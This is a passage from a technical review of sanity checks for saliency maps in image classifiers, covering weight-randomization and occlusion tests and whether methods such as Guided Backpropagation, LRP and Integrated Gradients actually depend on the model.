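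The usual way of drawing the maps also hid the change. When positive and negative scores were drawn in separate colours, parts of an "8" changed sign as the randomization proceeded, and attributions that had covered whole strokes broke up. The difference in class score between image and baseline had shrunk towards zero, so the scores added up to almost nothing, but rescaling each map to the full range of brightness hid this.

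This is a convincing defence of Integrated Gradients against the charge of insensitivity, but it covers one method and one dataset, and Sundararajan and Taly say they haven't shown the maps to be trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues then replaced the workshop paper with their NeurIPS paper, which reports both signed and absolute correlations. Users who look at the maps still have a problem, because a program that displays only absolute scores removes the part of an Integrated Gradients map that responded to the weights.

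Keeping the signs doesn't improve the test results for the z+ rule, because its scores for a given class all have the same sign. It doesn't improve them for Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16 either. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the last layer left its maps unchanged, including the signs.

### Tasks on which a random network gives the right picture

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. The map for a network with random weights may highlight it too, if the untrained layers respond to strokes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the similarity of two such maps is not evidence for or against the method. They suspect that ImageNet has a similar problem, because its photographs tend to show a single centred object that matches the label.

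They restate the weight randomization test as a question about cause and effect: how much does the choice between a trained and a random model change the map? In their diagram, the task $T$ influences the model $M$, which learns from it, and the image $X$, which comes from the same data. The model and the image both influence the map $S$. Besides the direct route from $M$ to $S$, there is then an indirect connection, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$, which could confound the comparison. To deal with it, Yona and Greenfeld average over tasks:

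$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random model. The original test is the case where the sum includes only the ordinary task.

For the second task, a network was trained to tell whole MNIST digits from half digits, using images in which the bottom half of each digit was deleted with a probability of one half. If both tasks are equally likely beforehand, a whole digit is twice as likely to come from ordinary MNIST as from the second task, so the differences for the two tasks get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. For Guided Backpropagation, the difference was about zero for ordinary MNIST but clearly not zero for the second task. The method therefore passes the revised test on the same images on which it failed the original test.

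The diagram is a weaker argument than it looks, because the indirect connection runs through the image, and the test blocks it by using the same image for both models. However, "the trained model" is a different network for each task, so a result for one task may not hold for another. This is a problem of generalization rather than confounding, but the practical advice is still to use more than one task.

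Yona and Greenfeld also built two tasks with several objects per image:

- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- They paired small photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Each pair combined a class from one group (such as espresso or banana) with a class from another (such as baboon or payphone), and only the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%.

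Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both highlighted it in the example maps. The maps of a random network looked different, and in the paired photographs they marked both halves. Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods, and the gradient had already passed the original test, so only the result for Guided Backpropagation changed. They conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

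Their results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model, but they don't show that it depends on the output weights. In each task, one kind of object never mattered, so the network could learn to filter it out in the convolutional layers. According to Nie and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation reconstructs whatever those layers let through, so the irrelevant object would disappear from the map even if the last layer had no effect on the map. A harder test would use one set of convolutional layers with two output layers, one for the digit and one for the shape. If each output's map still highlighted the correct object, the method would have to be using the output weights.

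### Why noise gets the best score

A method can also pass the weight randomization test without responding to the model. The test counts low similarity as good, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative random maps get the best possible SSIM.

Their first theorem concerns matching patches of two maps, $A$ from the original network and $B$ from the randomized one. It holds the patch means and variances fixed and assumes that the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ isn't negative. The expected size of the SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

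$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2}.$$

If both means are equal, the part of the SSIM formula that compares brightness is 1 and only the other part matters. With both variances equal to 1 and $c_2 = 0.03$, it becomes

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + 0.03}{2.03}.$$

The score is about 0.90 when the covariance is 0.9 and about 0.015 when it is 0. A procedure that draws fresh random numbers for every map has a covariance of 0, so it gets a near-perfect score without using the network.

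Real methods are somewhere in between, and noise lowers their similarity scores. Suppose we add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each of the maps with a covariance of 0.9. Each map now has a variance of 4. Scaling the variance back to 1 reduces the covariance to $0.9/4 = 0.225$, and the SSIM falls from 0.90 to 0.24. The part of the map that depends on the network is as insensitive as before, but the score now makes its response look large.

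Treating low SSIM as a pass favours gradients because, in deep ReLU networks, they statistically resemble noise. The slope changes abruptly wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so gradients at neighbouring pixels or for slightly different networks can have little in common. Gradient times input keeps this noise, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad reduce it by averaging. Binder and colleagues conclude that low SSIM values can't distinguish the effect of randomizing the model from noise in the method.

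Other similarity measures don't solve the problem. Spearman's rank correlation also takes its lowest non-negative value, zero, when the ranks are unrelated. Binder and colleagues also considered the mean squared difference between maps after scaling each map by its root mean square. By this measure, two uncorrelated maps with means near zero differ by 2, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that in the team's ImageNet experiments.

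Comparing the gradient with random numbers is unfair in one respect, because the gradient always returns the same map for the same network and image. The random procedure doesn't, so running each method twice would distinguish them. A noisy gradient can also correctly describe how small changes in the pixels affect the network's output. The theorem shows that low similarity is poor evidence of quality, but it doesn't show that the gradient is wrong.

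Independent noise can only lower the similarity between two maps, so it can explain why the gradient did well but not why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed nearly the same. Binder and colleagues address the latter with a separate argument about structure that survives in the lower layers.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that show an effect. In the version published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, they added that anyone who tunes a method's settings on this test may end up choosing the noisiest ones (Binder et al., 2023).

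### Passing by competition between classes

Soon after the original tests appeared, Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, found a way to make failing methods pass. They compute a map for every class and let the classes compete for each pixel. The chosen class keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher one for that pixel, and keeps a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. All its other scores become zero. With made-up scores for three classes:

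| Pixel | Cat | Dog | Bird | Left in the map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

The second pixel supports "cat" but supports "dog" even more, so it is removed. This comparison is fair only if the pixel scores for different classes are on a common scale. Gupta and Arora rely on completeness for this, which means that the pixel scores for each class add up to that class's score. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input has this property because multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. For VGG-19, which has biases, they found that the sums were still roughly proportional to the class scores.

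Randomizing any single layer of VGG-19, including the last, made the gradient times input map with competition almost blank, while the ordinary gradient times input map still showed the bird. In an MNIST network trained on shuffled labels, competition removed the outline of the "3". It also removed much of the bird from LRP maps of VGG-16.

The maps are blank because there are so many classes. After randomization, each of $k$ classes is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel. Gupta and Arora conclude that the chosen class's map drops a pixel with probability $1 - 1/k$. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so the probability is closer to $1 - 2/k$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the map keeps about two pixels in a thousand. In a trained network, the predicted class's score is typically two to four times as high as the others, so its map keeps many more pixels.

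However, a procedure that knows nothing about which pixels mattered can pass in the same way. Suppose it takes the score $S_k$ of each class and divides it among the pixels in proportion to their brightness:

$$m_{k,i} = S_k\,\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

These scores satisfy completeness. In the trained network, the predicted class has the highest score and wins every pixel, so its map is a copy of the photograph. After randomization, that class almost never has the highest or lowest score of the thousand classes, so its map is usually blank. The procedure would pass the randomization test about as clearly as Gupta and Arora's method, although it would give the same map for any two networks that predict the same class.

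Sixt and colleagues showed that the z+ rule's maps for different classes approach multiples of one pattern. Competition between classes would therefore keep nearly the whole pattern for the class with the strongest map and delete it for the rest. The result would depend on the last layer through the class scores, but the pattern would still contain almost no information about why the network scored that class highest.

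Competition makes more sense for gradient times input, because that method's signs and ranking already depend on the later layers. In this case, competition changes the question to which pixels favour a given class over all the others. That is a reasonable question, but passing the randomization test isn't evidence that the map shows those pixels correctly.

### The smoothed and efficient tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. It proposes two new versions of the weight randomization test to try to repair it.

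The smoothed test deals with noise by applying SmoothGrad's averaging to every method. It averages a method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, once for the original network and once for the randomized one, and compares the two averages with SSIM.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, smoothing raised the SSIM of the gradient methods strongly and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or the z+ rule, as one would expect from Binder and colleagues' theorem. Noise therefore explains part of the gradient's advantage, but the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Some noise probably remains after averaging 50 copies, though Hedström and colleagues found little further change with 300.

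The efficient test doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex a map is before and after randomizing the whole network. To get the complexity $\xi$ of a map $e$, it sorts the scores into 100 bins, takes the fraction $p_i$ in each bin and computes the entropy:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{test score} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $\hat e$ is the map of the random network. A random network's output is less certain, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex. For a small example, suppose there are four bins. The original map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others, and the random network's map is spread evenly. The entropies are 0.94 and 1.39, and the test score is 0.47.

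This test ranks Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the original result. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset, and the margins were small. LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below random maps.

The new ranking doesn't vindicate Guided Backpropagation, because a histogram ignores where the attribution scores are. If randomization moved every highlight to a different part of the picture but left the histogram unchanged, the test score would be 0, the same as if the map hadn't changed. A map that keeps its outline but gains some faint noise can still get a good test score. The test handles random maps better than SSIM does, because they are about equally complex before and after randomization. Gupta and Arora's nearly blank maps would probably do badly, because almost all their attribution scores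 fall into one bin after randomization.

Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistent the tests are. A good test should give stable results after tiny disturbances to the images or weights, and different results after severe ones. They scored each test from 0 to 1 on 16 combinations of network, dataset and attribution methods. The efficient test came first in nine, the smoothed test in seven and the original in none. But all the scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74, and in one VGG-16 comparison the three tests scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. A test can also be consistent without measuring the right thing.

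The maps also changed much more when randomization started at the input than when it started at the output, although randomizing a single layer at either end reduced both ImageNet networks to chance accuracy. Even the maps from Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected when randomization started at the output, changed noticeably. This is unsurprising for Guided Backpropagation, because its map is a sum of first-layer filters. But starting at the input makes it easy to miss the more serious failure, a map that doesn't depend on the last layer, because randomizing the earlier layers has already changed the map.

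Hedström and colleagues count every method they tested as passing the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend, because every method changed to some degree. How much this means depends on what the experimenter randomized. A change after randomizing the whole network shows only that some of the weights matter.

### Tests in use in 2025 and 2026

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no standard protocol or consensus.

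*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial image classifiers, uses the efficient test together with a class-change test, which measures the SSIM between the maps for two classes. This is sensible because the class-change test covers class sensitivity, which the efficient test can miss. But the SSIM values have the same weakness as before, because a noisy method gets a low similarity between classes whether or not its maps are informative about either class.

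*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) still uses the original test. It introduces a method for explaining how far apart a network places two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly. Randomizing the layers cumulatively, from either end of the network, gave maps whose rank correlations with the original were between −0.24 and 0.30. Randomizing only one layer at a time gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.92. The paper's conclusion that the maps depend strongly on the model is fair for the network as a whole, but randomizing one of the layers apparently had little effect on the map.

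In 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* also kept the original cascade, alongside its distance between backward calculations.

### Failures that survive the corrections

Sign, task, noise and layer order affect the reported failures very differently:

| Reported result | What undermines it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are insensitive to the weights | Keeping the signs | No |
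| Guided Backpropagation ignores the whole model | The corrected code, other tasks, randomizing from the bottom | No |
| The gradient is better than Guided Backpropagation because its SSIM is lower | Noise; the efficient test reverses the order | Not as a ranking |
| Guided Backpropagation ignores the last layer of VGG-16 | Nothing so far | Yes |
| The z+ rule gives nearly the same map for every class | Nothing so far | Yes, on the networks tested |

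The two surviving failures don't depend on the similarity measure. Guided Backpropagation's maps for VGG-16 are identical, so any measure would show no change between them. For the z+ rule, the evidence includes Sixt and colleagues' test with random relevance. That test keeps the signs, and noise would have lowered the similarity in it.

The objection about tasks is harder to rule out for maps of two classes, since both classes may depend on the only object in the picture. But it can't explain the result with random relevance. Two unrelated random lists at an upper layer weight the units there in unrelated ways, so there is no reason to expect a correct method to produce the same map for both.

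## Occlusion tests that favour methods which failed randomization

Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules do well on occlusion tests, which measure how much a model's output changes when the pixels that a map ranks highest are hidden. But Guided Backpropagation ignores the last layer of VGG-16, which seems a good reason to stop using it to explain classifications. Binder and colleagues began their critique of the randomization test with this conflict.

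### Blurring the highest-ranked patches

Binder and colleagues ran an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 validation images. They made a blurred copy of each image, found the 30 square regions with the highest average attribution, and replaced them one after another with the matching patches of the blurred copy. The regions were 15 pixels wide in the main experiment and 8 in the supplement. If the 30 regions don't overlap, they cover about 13% of a standard 224 by 224 image at the larger size and 4% at the smaller.

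At both sizes, the class probability fell substantially more with Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. The results appear only as curves. On the same networks, Guided Backpropagation did worse than the three gradient methods in the randomization test.

The LRP variants in this comparison weren't all positive-only rules. One of them chooses β separately for each unit, so that the ratio of negative to positive relevance matches the ratio of negative to positive contributions on the forward pass, and caps β at 3. For contributions of 4, 2 and −1, the ratio is 1/6, which makes β 0.2 and the shares 0.80, 0.40 and −0.20. These are the shares of the basic rule, which doesn't lose the later layers. (The supplement's final formula for β has a sign error, so these figures use the ratio from which Binder and colleagues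 derive it.)

The gradient can do worse on this test without being wrong, because it gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, while blurring a patch is a large change to many pixels at once. Integrated Gradients describes a large change, but usually one from a black image. In the earlier example of a score that levels off at 1, it correctly gives a feature value of 2 an attribution of 1. If blurring moves the feature from 2 to 1.5, the score doesn't change, so the attribution is treated as a mistake in the occlusion test.

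Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that the results depend on what replaces the occluded region. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) also warns that the blurring in its own deletion test changes the data distribution, even though it preserves the coarse statistics of an image.

### What a random top can't change

Noise lowers similarity scores, which helps to explain why the gradient did well under randomization. To explain why Guided Backpropagation and LRP did badly, Binder and colleagues point to the layers that top-down randomization leaves alone. They write the network as

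$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $\theta_R$ for the random weights above them. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $\theta_R$ can make the output respond to it. A correct map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization.

Suppose the lower layers compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ and ignore a third pixel. With output weights of $(2, 1)$, the gradient is $(3, 1, 0)$. With random output weights of $(-1, 2)$, it is $(1, -3, 0)$. If the lower layers ignore most of a picture's pixels, correct maps for the two sets of weights will agree over most of their area.

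The argument is exact for pixels that the lower layers ignore, but less strict for pixels to which they respond weakly, because a large random weight can amplify a weak response. The rest of the map can still change. In the example, one value changes sign and the second pixel's value becomes larger than the first's in absolute size, so a method that returned $(3, 1, 0)$ both times would still be wrong.

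Binder and colleagues demonstrated the effect on VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five seeds, and computed LRP maps for the true class. They used the γ-rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the dense ones. Both before and after randomization, the maps marked facial features and a hat, the outline of a fish, and a ball, a flagstick and a hole. They left the lake surface, the grass and the skin mostly unmarked. The team then explained the sum of the activations at layer 12, which does not depend on a class, and found that uniform surfaces were already less relevant there.

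The demonstration shows that the lower layers determine much of an LRP map. The dispute is over whether they should determine so much of it, and we can't use LRP maps to settle that without first assuming that LRP is correct.

A second argument covers the pixels that do matter. Consider a unit with normally distributed random weights of mean zero, and divide its inputs into $n_L$ large ones and $n_S$ small ones, with every large input at least $K$ times any small one. If the large inputs contribute a positive total, the probability that the small inputs contribute more is at most

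$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\Big(K\sqrt{n_L/n_S}\Big).$$

For $K = 10$ and equal numbers of small and large inputs, this probability is about 3%. With nine times as many small inputs as large ones, it is about 9%. Strongly activated regions therefore tend to dominate the output regardless of the random weights above them. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three networks and found that they were low.

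This argument is mostly about the size of a contribution, not its sign. Random weights are as likely to make a strong region count against the class as for it, so a correct map should often still highlight the region but with the opposite sign. Binder and colleagues accept that their objection applies most strongly to tests that drop the signs. Neither argument explains why Guided Backpropagation's maps for VGG-16 keep even their signs when the last layer is randomized.

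### Networks with skip connections

In a ResNet, each block adds the output of its weighted layers to a copy of its input, which bypasses them through a skip connection. Randomizing a layer inside the block leaves the copy intact. If the layers above are roughly linear, the output is approximately

$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x),$$

and only $A$ depends on the random weights. For any method whose maps add up in the same way, the part of the map that explains $B$ must stay the same.

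Binder and colleagues randomized individual layers of a ResNet-34 and plotted all 1,000 class scores for three ImageNet images before and after. The old and new scores were significantly correlated. The LRP maps also changed little after they randomized the second convolution of the last block. LRP can separate the relevance passing through the skip connection from the relevance passing through the weights. The skip part hardly changed, while the weighted part, which was weaker, changed a lot.

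This is their most convincing argument because it relies on the class scores and doesn't depend on any map being correct. If the scores barely change, an explanation that changes completely is suspect. Anyone who randomizes a single layer should therefore check how much the output changed.

But the argument doesn't cover the most serious failures. Cascading randomization starts at the final dense layer, which no skip connection bypasses, so there is no reason to expect the class scores to resemble the old ones once that layer has new random weights. VGG-16 has no skip connections. The z+ rule also produces near-identical maps for different classes within a single trained network, which can't be a side effect of randomization.

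Binder and colleagues suggest two fixes: comparing only the pixels that the lower layers respond to, and excluding the part of the map that passes through skip connections. They consider both hard to define for networks in general.

### How well an edge detector does

Good occlusion results may not be strong evidence for Guided Backpropagation, because a map might do well without depending on the model. When patches are occluded by blurring, the picture changes only where its brightness varies. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbours turns the row 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 into 1, 1, 1, 2.3, 3.7, 5, 5, 5, which changes only the two pixels at the edge. An edge detector would therefore pick out the patches that blurring alters most, without using the model. Binder and colleagues compared only attribution methods, but other researchers have included an edge detector as a control.

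*IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) divides images into coherent segments and replaces the highest-ranked segments with the mean colour. Its score is the area above the curve of the class score as segments are replaced, so higher is better. The controls were a random order and the Sobel filter, an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks, every attribution method beat the random order, and all except LIME beat the edge detector. On photographs of skin lesions, which an Xception network sorted into seven diseases, the edge detector beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

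Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used the same two controls but retrained the network after removing pixels, since a network may otherwise fail just because it was not trained on images with missing pixels. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it.

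| Map | Skin lesions, segments removed (higher is better) | ImageNet accuracy in %, 90% of pixels removed, retrained (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.2 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge detector | 30.3 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 25.7 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29.2 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 33.0 | 70.38 |

Of these five maps, Guided Backpropagation is the best in one test and the worst in the other. On the skin lesions it gains 13.8 points over the random order, while the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gains 11.1. Rieger and Hansen caution that they fine-tuned the network on a small dataset and that the result needs confirmation.

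The retraining result isn't conclusive evidence against Guided Backpropagation either. The retrained network is a different network and may use pixels that the original ignored. Blanking the pixels along an outline can also leave the outline visible in the blank colour, which random deletion doesn't do. With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation slightly beat both controls on all three datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 72.29%, compared with 72.65% for random removal and 72.89% for the edge detector. Hooker and colleagues nevertheless write that it did worse than random removal at every level.

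How researchers process the maps can matter more than which method they choose. When Hooker and colleagues squared the Guided Backpropagation scores for 15 noisy copies of each image and averaged them, accuracy at 90% removal dropped from 70.38% to 15.53%. The processed maps seemed to remove whole objects instead of scattered pixels. They didn't process the edge detector's maps in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a related effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing alone made one method perform as well as the best.

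A method's rank also depends on the order of removal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in CIFAR-10 images. The edge detector ranked low when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels first, but among the best when they replaced the lowest-scoring ones first. Deep Taylor decomposition, a close relative of the z+ rule, also did well in the second case. Both methods give low scores to flat areas, which a network hardly needs, but replacing pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast without removing the edge. *EvalAttAI* (2023) found similar reversals between deletion and insertion, which adds pixels in order of rank.

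*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tests a map with even less content. Fake-CAM gives every pixel the same score except one in the corner, which gets zero. Multiplying an image by this map leaves almost all of it intact, so VGG-16's confidence dropped by an average of only 0.15%, against 66.42% for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM did much worse than Grad-CAM on deletion (32.87 against 11.12, where lower is better) but beat it on insertion (35.70 against 19.56, where higher is better), even though its tied scores give no order for inserting those pixels. On the other five networks, Grad-CAM did better on insertion.

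### The right pixels for the wrong class

Guided Backpropagation beat the edge detector in Rieger and Hansen's tests, so edges alone don't explain its success there. Its maps depend on what the early layers have learned to detect, which can help locate the pixels that a network relies on. But an occlusion test that tracks only one class per picture can't show whether the map would differ for another class.

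Suppose a picture contains only a cat, and a network gives "Persian cat" a score of 9 and "spaniel" a score of 4. Hiding the cat lowers these scores to 2 and 1, so a method that marks the cat for both classes will do well on the occlusion test for either class. Now add a dog to the picture. If the method still marks the cat first for "spaniel", hiding the marked region will leave most of the spaniel score intact, and the experimenter will see the mistake.

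*GANMEX* (2020) divides the classes into pairs and computes maps of why an image belongs to one class of the pair and not the other. It then removes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains a classifier for each pair. Maps that used a generated counterfactual image as their baseline did better than maps with a baseline of zero. Although the maps compare two classes, the test only uses maps that explain each image in favour of its own label.

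The occlusion and randomization results are therefore compatible. A map can mark a skin lesion because the early layers respond to it, and hiding the lesion can confirm that the network's output depends on it. But if the map would look the same for every disease, a doctor still can't learn from it why the network classified the lesion as melanoma rather than a harmless mole.

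## Whether insensitivity to the model shows that a map is wrong

The argument that an insensitive map is a wrong map has three premises:

1. Someone offers the map as the reason why this model gave this class its score.
2. The correct answer to that question differs between two models, or between two classes of the same model.
3. The method returns the same map in both cases.

If all three are true, the map is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

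This argument doesn't require knowing the correct map. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the score for "Persian cat" and lowers the score for "spaniel". The correct sensitivities at that pixel have opposite signs, so a method that gives it the same value for both classes is wrong for at least one of them. But the argument doesn't show which one, or how large the error is.

The second premise doesn't require a single correct answer either. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) rejects the idea of "the" correct explanation and allows that an explanation can be good on many different grounds. For the score $3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$, the map $(3, 1)$ is correct as sensitivity and $(3, 5)$ is correct as contribution. For a second class with the score $-3x_1 - x_2$, the correct maps are $(-3, -1)$ and $(-3, -5)$. Neither of the first two maps is correct for the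 second class, so a method that returns the same map for both classes is wrong about at least one of them, whichever reading is used.

Defenders of these maps usually dispute the first premise. Kim (2021), who helped design the randomization tests, said in a talk that the question for such methods is "Why was this a Junco bird?" The same drawing of a bird could perfectly answer the question of where the edges are. The argument therefore shows only that a map is wrong as an answer to a particular question.

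More generally, Adebayo and colleagues also argue that every explanation method is invariant to some changes in the model or the data, and that an invariance is a reason to reject the method only if it is incompatible with the task. For example, adding 7 to a class score doesn't change the gradient, and it shouldn't, because a constant has no effect on how the score responds to any pixel.

### When the correct answer stays the same

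The second premise is sometimes false. For instance, if the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a pixel, the pixel's correct score is zero whatever weights the upper layers have.

Two classes can have the same correct map. In a network that outputs the probabilities of two classes, whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. The two gradients differ only in sign, so a map of their absolute values should look the same for both classes.

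With a thousand classes, this defence requires the correct sensitivities for all of them to be multiples of one pattern. Any small change to the picture would then move all the scores in fixed proportion, and none could raise the score for "Persian cat" without also changing the score for "spaniel". Sixt and colleagues report that the gradient, unlike the z+ rule, doesn't converge to a rank-1 matrix. The correct sensitivities for different classes therefore don't share one pattern, so a method that returns one pattern for every class can't be correct.

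*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) uses such exceptions to argue more broadly that failing the weight randomization test doesn't show that a method is generally insensitive to the weights, because the result depends on how the method, the model and the task interact. This is right, but "task" has two meanings here. Yona and Greenfeld varied the task the network learned, such as naming digits or shapes, whereas Adebayo and colleagues are concerned with the task of the person using the map, such as debugging a model.

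A saliency map's validity depends on the learning task, because a different task can change the correct answer, and on the user's task, because different users may need answers to different questions. Once the model, image and question are fixed, neither kind of dependence justifies a wrong answer.

### Weak and partial dependence

The third premise is rarely exactly true. Guided Backpropagation's maps for VGG-16 stay identical when the last layer is random, but the z+ rule's maps for two classes do differ slightly. A version of the argument covers this case too. Let $a$ and $b$ be the correct maps for two classes, and let $m_a$ and $m_b$ be the maps that the method returns. By the triangle inequality,

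$$\|m_a - a\| + \|m_b - b\| \;\geq\; \|a - b\| - \|m_a - m_b\|.$$

If the correct maps differ from each other more than the returned maps do, the total error of the two returned maps is at least as large as the shortfall.

After scaling, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" differed by a total of 0.000371. If the correct maps, on the same scale, differed by 0.1 at each of ten pixels, for a total of 1, the errors in the two z+ maps would add up to at least 0.9996, almost the entire difference between the correct maps.

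Contrastive methods subtract one map from another to use the small difference that remains, so a defender could argue that this difference still contains information. But the subtraction produces a new map that needs its own tests, and the difference can be tiny. In Sixt and colleagues' six-layer network, the z+ rule turned two unrelated lists of relevance values into results with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, which corresponds to an angle of less than a tenth of a degree.

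Guided Backpropagation is easier to defend, since its maps clearly depend on the early layers. But two models with the same early layers and different last layers can give the same picture different classes for different reasons, and their maps will be the same. The maps could still be used to answer a question about the early layers alone.

### Restating the question

Adebayo and colleagues allow that a user might still learn something about the architecture from a map that doesn't depend on learned weights. This is possible because an untrained network is already biased towards some patterns over others. Researchers have removed noise from a picture, increased its resolution or filled in missing parts by fitting a network with random starting weights to that picture alone. Adebayo and colleagues add that such a map is suitable only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

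Guided Backpropagation doesn't answer a question about the architecture alone well either. Nie and colleagues found that randomizing the first layer of VGG-16 made the Guided Backpropagation map blurry. The architecture hadn't changed, so the correct answer hadn't either, and at least one of the two maps is wrong. A restated question therefore has to fit the changes that alter a map as well as those that don't.

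A map that ignores the later layers is better suited to showing which parts of the picture the early layers respond to. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this may be enough for some medical uses, and give the example of a study that applied the z+ rule to brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. Their suggestion is strongest when a radiologist wants to know where the network has detected something so that she can examine the tissue there herself, and doesn't need to know how the last layer used what was detected.

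She couldn't label the map "evidence for Alzheimer's", though, because the map for "healthy" might mark the same places. She would also need evidence that the later layers used the features that the early layers detected. Even the claim about local features needs checking, because the modified backpropagation methods tend to highlight contours, and Sixt and colleagues cite a finding by Geirhos and colleagues that image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. For example, a network may label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

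A saliency map can also be useful without explaining the network. Adebayo and colleagues mention a program that uses Guided Backpropagation as one step in detecting shadows in ultrasound images. If the shadows it finds are real, it doesn't matter for this purpose why the network gave any class its score.

So restating the question can be legitimate. To tell a legitimate restatement from an excuse, it helps to ask when the question was stated, whether anyone can check the answer without the method, and what the answer is for.

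If someone chooses the question a saliency map is supposed to answer after seeing the map, a match between the two proves little, even if the answer is correct. Many saliency methods had no precise question to begin with. Chaszczewicz notes that the best-known ones, including Guided Backpropagation, were introduced without quantitative evaluation, and that the paper that introduced SmoothGrad relied on visual assessment because no ground truth was available. A question chosen later can still be a good one, but it needs new evidence, and the sharpness of the existing maps doesn't count.

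Researchers should also be able to check the answer by other means. *Put it to the Test* argues that the outputs of explanation methods can contribute to scientific understanding only after researchers make them testable. For the ultrasound program, an expert can mark the shadows by hand. For the early layers, an experimenter can record which units respond to which parts of the picture.

Of these conditions, having a use for the answer is the easiest to misjudge. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures what an explanation can add to a particular decision, and reanalyses two studies in which people worked with an AI system. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive hotel reviews, but most could add little to what people did without them when judging the sentiment of a text. This method is a good way to find out whether an explanation is useful, but not whether it is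 true.

### Eight methods with stated questions

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and several other methods don't need a question made up afterwards. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of them do the same kind of thing: each fits a simple model $g$ to the network $f$ in some neighbourhood of the input $x_0$,

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

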